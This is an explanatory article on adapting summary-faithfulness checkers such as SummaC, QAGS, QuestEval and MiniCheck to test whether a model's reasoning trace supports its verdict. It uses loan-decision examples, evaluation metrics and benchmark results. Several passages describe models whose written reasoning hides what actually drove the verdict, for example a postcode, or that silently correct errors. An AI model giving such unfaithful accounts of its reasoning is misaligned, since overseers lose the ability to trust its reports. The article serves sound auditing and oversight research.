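# Using summary-faithfulness metrics to check whether a model's reasoning supports its verdict

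## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to support its verdict?

Many current large language models answer a question in two parts. They first write out their reasoning, sometimes at great length, and then give a short verdict, such as a label, an option letter, a score or a decision. The written reasoning is called the reasoning trace. People who have to check a model's decisions read the trace to see why the model decided as it did, which makes sense only if the verdict is related to the trace.

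A model's reasoning sometimes does not support its verdict. For example, a model that decides on loan applications for a bank might write in its trace that the applicant's income covers the repayments, that the applicant has never missed a payment, and that bank policy is to approve every applicant who meets both conditions, but then give the verdict "reject".

A person spots the mismatch at once, but nobody can read a million traces. Researchers in automatic summarisation have spent years building tools that check whether a summary contains only what its source document supports. These tools compare two texts, so they might also catch decisions like this one by comparing the verdict with the trace. Whether they can depends on what "support" means, and people use the word in several ways.

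### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

The basic vocabulary comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test suite of sentence pairs about negation, distinguishes three relations by what happens to the hypothesis if the premise is true. With "The applicant has never missed a payment" as the premise, they look like this:

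- Entailment: the hypothesis must be true. "The applicant did not miss the March payment."
- Contradiction: the hypothesis must be false. "The applicant missed the March payment."
- Neutrality: the hypothesis could be true or false. "The applicant owns a car."

"Must" is stricter than many working definitions. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reprints the guidelines of an early entailment competition, which accept an entailment whenever a typical human reader of the premise, who may draw on common background knowledge, would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The looser standard matters because little everyday reasoning guarantees its conclusion. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) gives the example of a fact-check that verifies the claim that a daffodil can live for more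 than two years because daffodils are perennials and perennials live for at least two years. Most readers would accept this reasoning, although it strictly leaves open the possibility that no daffodil lives longer than exactly two years.

In the loan case, the trace's three statements together entail "approve", but no single one is enough. A bank cannot both approve and reject the same application, so the trace contradicts "reject". If the model had instead written that the applicant once missed a payment, the trace would be neutral towards "reject", because the policy as the model stated it specifies only what happens to applicants who meet both conditions.

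### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Someone who believes that a model's reasoning supports its verdict could mean any of the following, or could be assuming all of them at once:

- Correctness: the verdict is right.
- Grounding: the reasoning has support in its source, here the applicant's file.
- Reasoning-to-verdict consistency: the verdict follows from the reasoning as written, whether or not either is correct.
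- Causation: the reasoning produced the verdict. Researchers usually speak of causal faithfulness, the somewhat fuller demand that the written reasoning reflect the process behind the verdict.

Each of these can hold while the other three fail. In the cases below, the bank approves applicants who meet both conditions and rejects everyone else.

| Facts in the file | Content of the trace | Verdict | What produced the verdict | The only property that holds |
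|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income, one missed payment | Sufficient income, no missed payment, so approve | Reject | The applicant's postcode | Correctness |
| Sufficient income, no missed payment | Sufficient income, no missed payment, so approve | Reject | The applicant's postcode | Grounding |
| Sufficient income, no missed payment | One missed payment, so reject | Reject | The applicant's postcode | Consistency |
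| Sufficient income, no missed payment | Sufficient income, no missed payment, an invented bankruptcy in the family, so approve | Reject | The word "bankruptcy" in the trace | Causation |

In the bankruptcy case, the invented detail caused the verdict if removing it would make the model approve the loan. Experiments on causation work in roughly this way. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts flawed reasoning into a model's trace and tests whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes stance. It treats consistency, causal influence and accuracy separately, and names two combinations that are easy to overlook. In a "faithful-incorrect" case, the model follows its reasoning to a wrong answer. In an "unfaithful-correct" case, it gives the right answer after a trace that does not lead there, for example because it corrected an error without saying so.

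Instructions for automatic graders also separate truth from consistency. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which describes a method for training models that handle images and text, tells the grader that if a model reasons that 1+1=3 and then answers 3, the answer must pass as consistent. The grading instructions in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) require independent scores for the facts in the reasoning and for the logical step to the answer. The logic score is 1 if the reasoning entails the answer, −1 if it contradicts the answer, and 0 if it is compatible with the answer but doesn't entail it. If the applicant's file confirms what the model wrote, the loan decision scores 1 for facts and −1 for logic.

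A mismatch between the trace and the verdict also does not prove that the verdict is wrong. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* that an answer that departs from the trace can be more accurate than the trace's conclusion, particularly when the trace reaches a correct result along the way but ends on an incorrect one. An auditor who finds a mismatch knows that the trace does not explain the verdict, but still has to find out which of the two to distrust.

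### An early statement of the problem

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, separated grounding from consistency in a study of GPT-3 and other models of that period, all now long outdated. They counted an explanation as factual, or grounded, if it was faithful to the passage the model had read, and as consistent if a human reader would see the model's answer as following from it.

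Two of their examples show the difference. In one, the model had to give the number of chapters in a Japanese artist's best-known manga. The passage gave 24, but the model wrote 64 in its explanation, which was the figure for another series, and then answered 64. The answer follows from the explanation, but the explanation is false. In the other example, the model had to say whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It correctly wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but then answered Atzerodt. The passage supports every statement in this explanation, but the answer contradicts them.

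On a set of difficult questions over several paragraphs, the authors read the explanations of one model, InstructGPT, by hand. When the model explained before answering, 79.6% of its explanations were factual and 91.2% were consistent, so roughly one in eleven failed to support the answer that came directly after it. On simpler, artificial questions they could also compare two orders of writing. InstructGPT's explanations were consistent 64.8% of the time when they came before the answer and 95.2% of the time when they came after it. An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer, so a high rate of consistency is entirely possible with no causation at all. (The three other models showed the same pattern on the artificial questions. On the difficult ones InstructGPT went the other way, with 82.0% for explanations written afterwards, so the order of writing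 does not settle how consistent a model will be.)

The problem persists in newer models. *AutoRubric* (2025) reproduces responses to a standard visual mathematics test in which the final answer differs from the result reached in the reasoning.

### Kinds of mismatch

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026), a framework for auditing transcripts from AI safety tests, sorts such cases in the most detail. Santano counts a transcript as consistent if a reader can follow how the reasoning leads to the answer. Hedging or exploring several options before settling on one does not make a transcript inconsistent. A one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question is also fine if the letter matches the conclusion of the reasoning. Santano then names six types of inconsistency, not all of which are failures of entailment.

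| Kind of mismatch | How it would look in a loan decision | Relation of the trace to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The trace ends in favour of approval; the verdict is "reject" | Contradiction |
| Abandonment | The trace favours approval but raises a doubt about the applicant's new job; the verdict is "approve", with no word on the doubt | Often still entailment |
| Contradictory reasoning | In the trace the income covers the repayments and also falls short of them; the verdict is "reject" | In strict logic, entailment of "reject" and of "approve" alike |
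| Apparent confusion | The trace wanders between interest rates and house prices and reaches no conclusion; the verdict is "reject" | Neutrality |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The whole trace is "The income looks fine"; the verdict is "approve, at 6% over five years" | Neutrality |
| Absent reasoning | The whole trace is "The task is to decide on a loan application"; the verdict is "reject" | Neutrality |

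The running example is a reversal, the kind of case entailment tools should handle best. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a real one when it had to say which stage of its own development a snippet of software configuration came from. The summary of its reasoning ended by pointing to evaluation, but the model chose the option for pretraining.

Abandonment is different because the trace can still support the verdict. In one of Santano's cases, a model considered whether a space mission should drill faster at the risk of killing local organisms. In its trace, it planned to refuse to make a recommendation and to offer some general remarks on the ethics, but its answer contained only the refusal. The trace does support that refusal. Entailment requires only that the verdict follow from the trace, so it doesn't penalize omissions, just as a summary may leave things out. The everyday kind of entailment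 fails only when the dropped consideration would have changed the decision.

When a model's reasoning is contradictory, the fault is inside the trace. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so a strict test of whether the verdict follows from the trace finds nothing wrong. Kotonya and Toni treat this as a separate property, coherence, which an explanation has if no set of statements within it is contradictory. The trace in the running example is coherent, but that does not help the applicant.

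Confused, perfunctory and absent reasoning mostly neither supports nor contradicts the verdict. These categories can overlap. Santano's example of perfunctory reasoning is a single sentence in which the model restates its task, but restating the question is also part of the definition of absent reasoning. A trace can also entail the verdict without giving a reason for it, as "This applicant should be rejected" does for the verdict "reject". Perfunctory and absent reasoning were the most common kinds that Santano's scanner flagged in unaltered transcripts. A tool that checks only for contradictions would miss most of these cases.

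### Why auditors want to work from the transcript

Directly testing whether a trace misrepresents how the model decided requires running the model again with an altered prompt or an altered trace. An auditor who has only last year's transcripts cannot do that. Commercial models also often have safeguards, such as signature checks, that hinder editing a trace, according to Han and colleagues. When they pasted the altered reasoning into the conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as something the user had written.

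Consistency, by contrast, is visible in the text. Santano argues that this makes it worth checking even though it is the weaker property. Evaluators often treat a trace as evidence, for instance that a model weighed an ethical question before it acted. If the trace and the action are unconnected, that evidence is worthless, whatever the reason for the gap. On this view, consistency is necessary but not sufficient for relying on traces. The transcript may also leave out reasoning, because the developer decides what goes into it. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only a summary of its reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the settings Santano used, returned none.

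Summary-faithfulness metrics seem suited to checking whether a model's reasoning supports its verdict, since an auditor would only have to treat the trace as the source and the verdict as the summary. *TRUE* (2022), a large comparison of these metrics, converted eleven datasets of summaries, dialogue replies, paraphrases and factual claims into pairs of texts, each labeled by whether the second text is consistent with the first. The label does not depend on whether either text is true. A check on reasoning needs the same standard, because it has to accept "1+1=3, so 3" as consistent despite the wrong arithmetic. Of the twelve metrics compared, those that used large NLI models and those that generated and answered questions did best across the different tasks.

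Ye and Durrett (2022) remarked that strong enough entailment models should in theory be able to assess explanations. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied an NLI model to the steps of written reasoning. They scored a chain by the worst contradiction between any two of its steps, counting the final answer as the last step. They also observed that nobody knew how often the stated steps really supported the final prediction. The analogy between summaries and verdicts is weak in one respect, because a verdict draws a conclusion that the trace may never state, whereas a summary mostly restates its source.

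### Measuring how good a checker is

Researchers test summary-faithfulness metrics by running them on cases that people have already labelled and counting the errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 loan decisions are inconsistent with their reasoning traces. A checker flags 80 of those 100, but also 90 of the 900 consistent decisions. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses the same counts in a worked example.

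Recall is the share of bad cases that the checker catches, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 80 out of 170, or 0.47. Plain accuracy is the share of all decisions that it sorts correctly, here 0.89. A checker that never flagged anything would score 0.90, because 90% of the decisions are good. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the accuracy on bad cases (0.80) and on good ones (0.90), which gives 0.85. A checker that never flags anything gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

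Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that really are inconsistent, which is one in ten in the example. Baygin and colleagues varied the base rate while keeping the error rates fixed. Precision fell from 0.889 when half the cases were bad to 0.008 when one in a thousand was, at which point more than 99 in 100 flags would be false alarms. Recall and balanced accuracy did not change.

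For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between checkers. They describe two candidates on a collection where 8.3% of cases were bad. The first caught 76% of the bad cases and cleared 85% of the good ones, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second had higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Their argument is about comparing how often different models misbehave, which both missed bad cases and wrongly flagged good ones can distort. An auditor who has to read every flagged case by hand will still want to know the checker's precision at the collection's base rate.

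All these figures require a checker that answers yes or no. Most summary-faithfulness tools give a score instead, so someone must choose a threshold below which a case counts as bad. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, explains it as the probability that the checker ranks a randomly drawn bad case as worse than a randomly drawn good one. A perfect checker scores 1 and a random one 0.5. A checker that scores 0.8 would rank an unsupported loan decision as worse than a sound one in four out of five such pairs. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it is convenient for comparing tools whose scores run on different scales, and *TRUE* uses it for its main comparison. However, an auditor still needs a threshold to flag individual decisions, and AUROC does not show where to set it.

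## How do entailment and question-answering checkers test a summary?

Automatic summarisers sometimes invent details or attach a true detail to the wrong person. Researchers have developed two main kinds of checker for these errors. An entailment checker gives the source and the summary to a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that the source entails the summary. A question-answering checker generates questions from the summary, answers them once from each text, and scores how well the answers agree.

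### From whole documents to pairs of sentences

The simplest entailment checker gives a natural language inference (NLI) model the whole source as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, and uses the model's probability of entailment as the score. Early attempts at this mostly failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2020 test in which ready-made NLI models told consistent summaries from inconsistent ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. In the paper's own example, a competitive NLI model gave a 0.91 probability of entailment to a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no basis in the document.

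Laban and colleagues blamed the length of the texts. NLI models are trained mainly on pairs of single sentences, and in pilot experiments they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair, producing a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. Here is an invented example for a loan applicant's file and a short summary of it. Each number is the probability that the sentence on the left entails the sentence at the top.

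| | "The applicant has always paid on time." | "The applicant earns $3,000 a month." | "The applicant owns a house." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The applicant's salary is $3,000 a month." | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| "The loan would cost $600 a month." | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "The applicant has never missed a payment." | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highest value in the column | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The simpler version of SummaC is called zero-shot because its aggregation rule needs no training. It keeps the highest value in each column and averages them:

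(0.95 + 0.97 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.65

Taking the maximum makes sense if a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the source. Taking the average is more questionable, because good sentences can offset a bad one. If nine sentences scored 0.96 and one about an invented house scored 0.03, the summary would still average 0.87. *TRUE* reports a manual analysis of 180 cases that at least one of the three best checkers misjudged, 21 of which were subtle inconsistencies. The study suggests taking the minimum instead of the average, which would catch more of these errors but also reject more good summaries.

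The maximum has a weakness too, since a single wrong value from the NLI model can decide a sentence's score. The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It counts how many values fall into each of 50 equal bands between 0 and 1. (With five bands, the first column above would become 2, 0, 0, 0, 1.) A small convolutional layer turns each summary sentence's counts into one score, using the same 50 learned weights for every sentence, and the checker averages these scores. Laban and colleagues trained the weights on 10,000 examples from FactCC, a dataset of real summaries altered automatically, for instance by paraphrasing or negating a sentence.

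The NLI model inside SummaC was trained on two other datasets, MNLI and VitaminC. MNLI is a large general collection of sentence pairs. For VitaminC, annotators saw a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit and wrote statements that one version supports and the other refutes. Its examples therefore often depend on a small detail, much like errors in summaries.

This choice of training data mattered about as much as the splitting. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on six collections of news summaries. With an NLI model trained only on MNLI, comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts raised the zero-shot result from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, sentence pairs and whole texts both scored 72.1%. Comparing each summary sentence with the whole document did slightly better, at 73.1%, and the learned aggregation reached 74.4%.

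### Larger models and better training data

Later entailment checkers mostly went back to reading long stretches of the source at once. *TRUE* trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset built around examples that NLI models get wrong, and gave it the whole source as the premise. Its average AUROC was 0.815, about the same as zero-shot SummaC's 0.814. A smaller T5 with the same training scored 0.768. All the leading checkers became less accurate once the source exceeded about 200 words, but the large T5 still scored above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 words, so length is less of an obstacle for a strong model than the SummaC experiments suggested.

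AlignScore, published in 2023, was trained on several related tasks rather than on NLI alone. It has only 355 million parameters but used 4.7 million training examples. It was the best specialised checker until *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) showed that training on far fewer, well-chosen examples could produce a better one.

Tang and colleagues thought that existing checkers overlooked some of the facts in a sentence that makes several claims, and had trouble combining information from different parts of the source. In one of their examples, the summary of an interview says that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. One of the four facts in that sentence is wrong, because the expert in the interview accepted the excuse about the weather and rejected only the one about labour. To detect the error, a checker has to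 combine two speakers' remarks and test each half of the sentence separately.

As no dataset taught these skills, the researchers used GPT-4 to write one. One of their two methods starts from a claim and works as follows:

1. A language model splits the claim into its individual facts, such as "The applicant can afford the loan."
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "The loan would cost $600 a month" and "The applicant has $900 a month to spare."
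3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents with one of the sentences left out. If a check confirms that the remaining information is not enough, the document becomes an example of missing support.

The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence. The researchers then delete the passage's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

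The two methods yielded only 14,000 examples, but when Tang and colleagues trained AlignScore further on them, its average balanced accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7%. Their best model, a 770-million-parameter version of T5 also trained on 21,000 difficult ANLI examples, reached 74.7%, close to the 75.3% of GPT-4, then one of the strongest general models. Running the small model on the whole test cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Splitting each claim into separate facts before checking it, as many earlier systems did, lowered the small model's accuracy by 1.4 points.

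NLI separates contradiction from neutrality, but MiniCheck merges them into a single label, "unsupported", because contradictions were rare in Tang and colleagues' test data. In the loan example, such a checker gives the same label to a trace that argues for the opposite verdict and to a trace that reaches no conclusion.

### Asking both texts the same questions

The idea behind question-answering checkers is that a faithful summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, put this into a formula for their checker QAGS. If X is the source, Y the summary, Q a question and A an answer, the score is the expected value

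E [ D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) ) ], with Q drawn from p(Q | Y)

Here p(Q | Y) is a probability distribution over possible questions about the summary. The other two distributions cover the possible answers to a question, one given the source and one given the summary, and D measures how similar these two distributions are. QAGS can't average over every possible question, so it approximates the formula with 20 likely ones and takes only the most probable answer from each text.

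A program first picks out names and noun phrases in the summary to serve as expected answers. A language model writes questions to fit them, and a filter removes duplicates, very short questions and any that the answering model cannot answer. For each remaining question, the answering model reads the source and the summary separately, and either copies out a few words from the text or predicts that it contains no answer. QAGS compares the two answers using F1, a measure of word overlap that is 1 if the words are identical and 0 if the answers have none in common. The final score is the average over all questions.

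Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a report on a rugby match:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | No answer | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

If these were the only questions, the summary would score 0.33. The summary credited one player with another's try. It also turned Ryan Hall's trip to the sin-bin, where players sit out a penalty, into a move to the club Leeds. The third question is slightly wrong because the source mentions an unbeaten run, which could include draws. This error affected both answers equally, so the score doesn't reflect it.

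QAGS agreed with human ratings much better than older metrics, which count the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.55 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.30 for the best older metric. The correlation was only 0.17 on XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily.

### Questions in the other direction

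QAGS draws its questions only from the summary, so it detects additions but not omissions. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions generated from the source. Their checker computes two scores:

- Precision: the average F1 between the source's answers and the summary's, over questions generated from the summary. This is essentially QAGS.
- Recall: the share of questions generated from the source that the summary can answer, with more weight on questions that a separate model rates as important.

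For recall, QuestEval uses the model's estimate of how likely it is that an answer exists, instead of comparing answers. This is because two wordings of the same answer can have an F1 of 0, as "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" do. The model's training data also included questions paired at random with unrelated paragraphs, to make it better at recognising when a text has no answer.

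The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A brief, accurate summary with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 would get 0.45. That may be a reasonable score for the summary's quality, but it is unhelpful for measuring faithfulness, since leaving things out doesn't make a summary false. Scialom and colleagues confirmed this when they found that precision alone correlated better with human ratings of consistency (0.47) than the combined score did (0.42).

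### Where errors enter

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested which stages of this kind of checker matter. They tried several components at each stage, kept the best combination, and then replaced one component at a time. The full checker had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on their development data. The last column gives the result with the weakest replacement.

| Stage | What QAFactEval does | How an error can enter | With the weakest replacement |
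|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing expected answers | Takes all noun phrases | Nothing asks directly about a wrong verb | 66.4% (names only) |
| Generating questions | Writes long questions that stay close to the summary's wording | A question is vague or contains an invented detail | 67.0% (a smaller model that paraphrases more) |
| Answering | Copies an answer from the source | The model copies the wrong words | 75.7% (a different model) |
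| Comparing answers | Uses a model trained on human judgments of similarity | Two wordings of one answer look different | 68.4% (exact match) |
| Handling unanswerable questions | Drops questions that the summary cannot answer; gives 0 if the source cannot | The model overlooks an answer that is there | 67.4% (neither rule) |

The wording of the questions mattered more than the skill of the answering model. In one example, the summary reported that the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. A fluent question generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the answer from the article was that Townsend shouldn't have been in the squad. That answer is reasonable, but its similarity score was only 0.30. QAFactEval's own question was clumsy and repeated most of the summary, but it produced the answer "Townsend's call-up" and a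 perfect score.

The answering model had a small effect, but Fabbri and colleagues varied only the model that supplied answers and used the same model throughout to decide whether a question had one. That decision matters a great deal. Suppose a summary dates an applicant's bankruptcy to 2019, while the file mentions 2019 only as the year of a house move. A model forced to answer "When did the applicant go bankrupt?" might copy "2019" from the file, and the invented bankruptcy would pass. Scoring unanswerable questions 0 prevents this, but it also penalizes correct statements when the model wrongly judges a question unanswerable. When a summary correctly stated that a band would perform two shows, the model found no answer in the article to "Who will perform two shows?" and the score was 0. If forced to answer, the model would have named the band, Twisted Sister, and the score would have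 been 0.80.

### Why the questions do not locate the error

Wang and colleagues presented their method as naturally interpretable because the questions and answers show which words of a summary are inconsistent and why. That would help anyone who has to act on a low score. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested the idea on QuestEval and QAFactEval, using three collections of news summaries in which annotators had marked the wrong words. On one collection, both checkers judged whole summaries considerably better than the simpler methods. But on all three, they were worse at locating errors than a trivial rule that marks a word as wrong if it does not occur in the source.

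The main cause is that questions repeat errors from the summary. One summary correctly mentioned that someone collected matchbox labels, but added "for the past 15 years", which was not in the article. To test the words "matchbox labels", a checker might generate the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good answering model classifies the question as unanswerable, because the article mentions nothing that has gone on for 15 years. The checker therefore marks "matchbox labels" as an error, even though those words are correct. The summary still deserves a low overall score because it contains an error elsewhere, which is why tests on whole summaries had not exposed the problem.

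QAFactEval's questions often inherit errors from the summary. In one collection, 93.1% of the questions generated from faulty summaries repeated at least one detail that the source did not contain. In another, the checker marked 92.8% of accurate phrases as accurate when the question had no inherited errors, but only 65.4% when it did.

Shorter questions inherit less from the summary, but they can be ambiguous. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire and several in an article that also mentions Norfolk and Lincolnshire. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths to replace the automatic ones. None of the lengths improved on QAFactEval's own questions. Choosing the best length for each phrase did help, but that requires already knowing where the errors are.

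The researchers concluded that better models would not solve this, and they recommended entailment checkers. They also pointed out that a long question, which contains nearly everything in the summary sentence, is in effect a weak entailment test with an extra step that can introduce errors. Their test collections contained only 346 summaries, all of news, but the argument about inherited errors does not depend on the subject matter.

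### Results up to 2024

The three large comparisons used different data and measures, so the columns below can't be compared with one another. The first and last columns give balanced accuracy.

| Checker | SummaC's six news collections | *TRUE* (AUROC) | LLM-AggreFact in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 72.1% | 0.814 | 67.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4% | not in the main comparison | 62.1% |
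| T5 trained on ANLI | not tested | 0.815 | not tested |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 0.714 | not tested |
| QAFactEval | 77.8% | not tested | 66.5% |
| AlignScore | not tested | not tested | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, best version | not tested | not tested | 74.7% |

Fabbri and colleagues reported QAFactEval's 77.8% after relabelling one of the six collections. On their version of the set, zero-shot SummaC scored 72.8% and SummaC-Conv scored 74.3%.

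LLM-AggreFact is the broadest of the three tests. Tang and colleagues assembled it from ten existing datasets, and most of its statements come from recent language models summarising documents or answering questions. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a checker gets a statement and one or more documents and must decide whether the documents logically support it.

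On this wider range of text, SummaC's learned aggregation falls almost six points behind the simple average, which it had beaten on news summaries, and QAFactEval loses its lead over zero-shot SummaC. The SummaC researchers tuned a threshold for each collection, while Tang and colleagues used the midpoint of the scale throughout. However, Tang and colleagues got similar results when they tuned the thresholds. Performance on news summaries therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well a checker will do on other kinds of text.

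Entailment and question-answering checkers make partly different mistakes. In *TRUE*, averaging the scores of the large T5, zero-shot SummaC and a question-answering checker called Q² gave an AUROC of 0.860, clearly better than any of the three alone. Question-answering checkers are slower. On the same hardware, Laban and colleagues measured roughly 430 documents a minute for SummaC and between 20 and 40 for the question-answering checkers.

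Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the human labels. In the *TRUE* study, the researchers reread 80 cases where the three best checkers all disagreed with the annotators, and found the annotators wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 cases, 10 labels were wrong.

### The newest detectors

Since 2024, larger and more general models have taken the leading positions. *HalluGuard* (2025), which proposes small reasoning models for the task, lists 77.6% on LLM-AggreFact for Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model. Since 2023, the company Vectara has used its own detector, HHEM, to publish how often language models add unsupported material. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes that work and a method based on a language-model judge, which they developed because of the limitations of existing detectors.

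In 2026, several companies released what they call decision models, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that these models held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact on 15 November 2026. Their system, also called GauntletScore, asks two decision models, and often a general language model, about each part of a statement and combines the answers by a fixed rule. Both are founders of the company that sells it. The table gives balanced accuracies, with MiniCheck for comparison.

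| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 60.6% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 63.9% | 60.2% |
| MiniCheck, best version of 2024 | 74.7% | 69.9% | 59.0% |

The order of the top systems means little, because the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide and the five decision models are within one point of each other. The 2026 averages also include an eleventh dataset, on which most systems do well. On the original ten, the best single model, nimble-v4-max, averages 78.4%, less than four points above MiniCheck.

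Progress has also been uneven across datasets. AggreFact-CNN, which pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, is the closest of these datasets to the task for which SummaC and QAGS were designed. The small MiniCheck model of 2024 did better on it than all five decision models. GauntletScore did better still, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time, but the dataset contains only 57 unsupported summaries, and GauntletScore's interval runs from 69.8% to 83.0%. Scores on ExpertQA, which consists of experts' questions and language models' answers, have hardly changed.

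An average can also hide a tendency to approve. When Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore's two decision models alone, the models accepted 89% and 88% of the supported statements but caught only 67% and 66% of the unsupported ones, so about a third of the unsupported statements would have passed.

One of the eleven datasets, REVEAL, takes its statements from written chains of reasoning, and the leading systems score around 90% on it. The benchmark tests grounding, meaning whether a document supports each statement, so a high score doesn't show that a system can tell whether a chain's conclusion follows from its steps.

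### Support that has to be inferred

The checkers work best when the source more or less states what the summary states. SummaC depends on this most heavily, because it requires each summary sentence to be entailed by a single source sentence. Laban and colleagues acknowledged that it may fail when a summary merges two source sentences into one. Wang and colleagues state a similar assumption for QAGS, that facts appear as stretches of text in both the article and the summary.

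Suppose the summary of the loan file also contained the sentence "The repayments would take a fifth of the applicant's income." This is correct, because the file gives a salary of $3,000 and repayments of $600. But neither of those sentences in the file entails it alone, so an accurate NLI model would put low values in the whole column, and SummaC would score the sentence about as low as the one about the invented house. A question-answering checker might generate the question "What share of the applicant's income would the repayments take?" The file contains no such figure to copy, so the question would count as unanswerable and score 0.

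MiniCheck relaxes the assumption by reading the document as a whole and training on examples that require the model to combine two sentences for each fact. Tang and colleagues still assume that a single document can support each claim, and they note that their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, does not require reasoning over widely separated evidence. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a checker can follow an argument through several steps.

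A verdict usually has to be inferred from several statements combined. In the loan example, "approve" follows only from the trace's three statements together, and no sentence in the trace states that this applicant should get the loan.

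## How are a reasoning trace and a verdict fed to such a checker?

A source document and its summary can serve as premise and hypothesis unchanged, but a trace and a verdict need preparation because a verdict like "Reject" is not a statement, and a trace often relies on rules that the model read but did not repeat. The same loan decision can pass or fail depending on the choices made in this preparation.

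### Writing the verdict as a sentence

A verdict can follow from a premise only if it can be true or false. A bare "B" or "7/10" is neither until someone adds the option's text or explains the scale.

| Verdict | Hypothesis for the checker |
|---|---|
| "Reject" | "Under its policy, the bank should reject this application." |
| "B", where option B is "Refer to a senior officer" | "Under its policy, the bank should refer this application to a senior officer." |
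| "7/10" | "This applicant's credit risk is 7 on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest)." |
| "False", for the claim "The applicant has missed a payment" | "It is false that the applicant has missed a payment." |

Numeric scores are still hard to check when the hypothesis states the scale. A trace that lists an applicant's strengths and weaknesses rarely entails a risk of exactly 7 rather than 6, so an accurate checker will label most such traces neutral. A sound trace is more likely to entail a coarser hypothesis, such as "This applicant's credit risk is above average".

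Another mistake in fact-checking is to use the claim itself as the hypothesis. This reverses the result whenever the verdict is "false". If the trace refutes the claim, it contradicts the hypothesis, so the checker flags a verdict the trace supports. If the trace supports the claim but the model still answers "false", the checker finds entailment and misses the mismatch. An auditor can use the claim as the hypothesis only by matching "true" with entailment, "false" with contradiction and "not enough information" with neutrality. This requires a checker that distinguishes all three relations, which MiniCheck, for example, does not.

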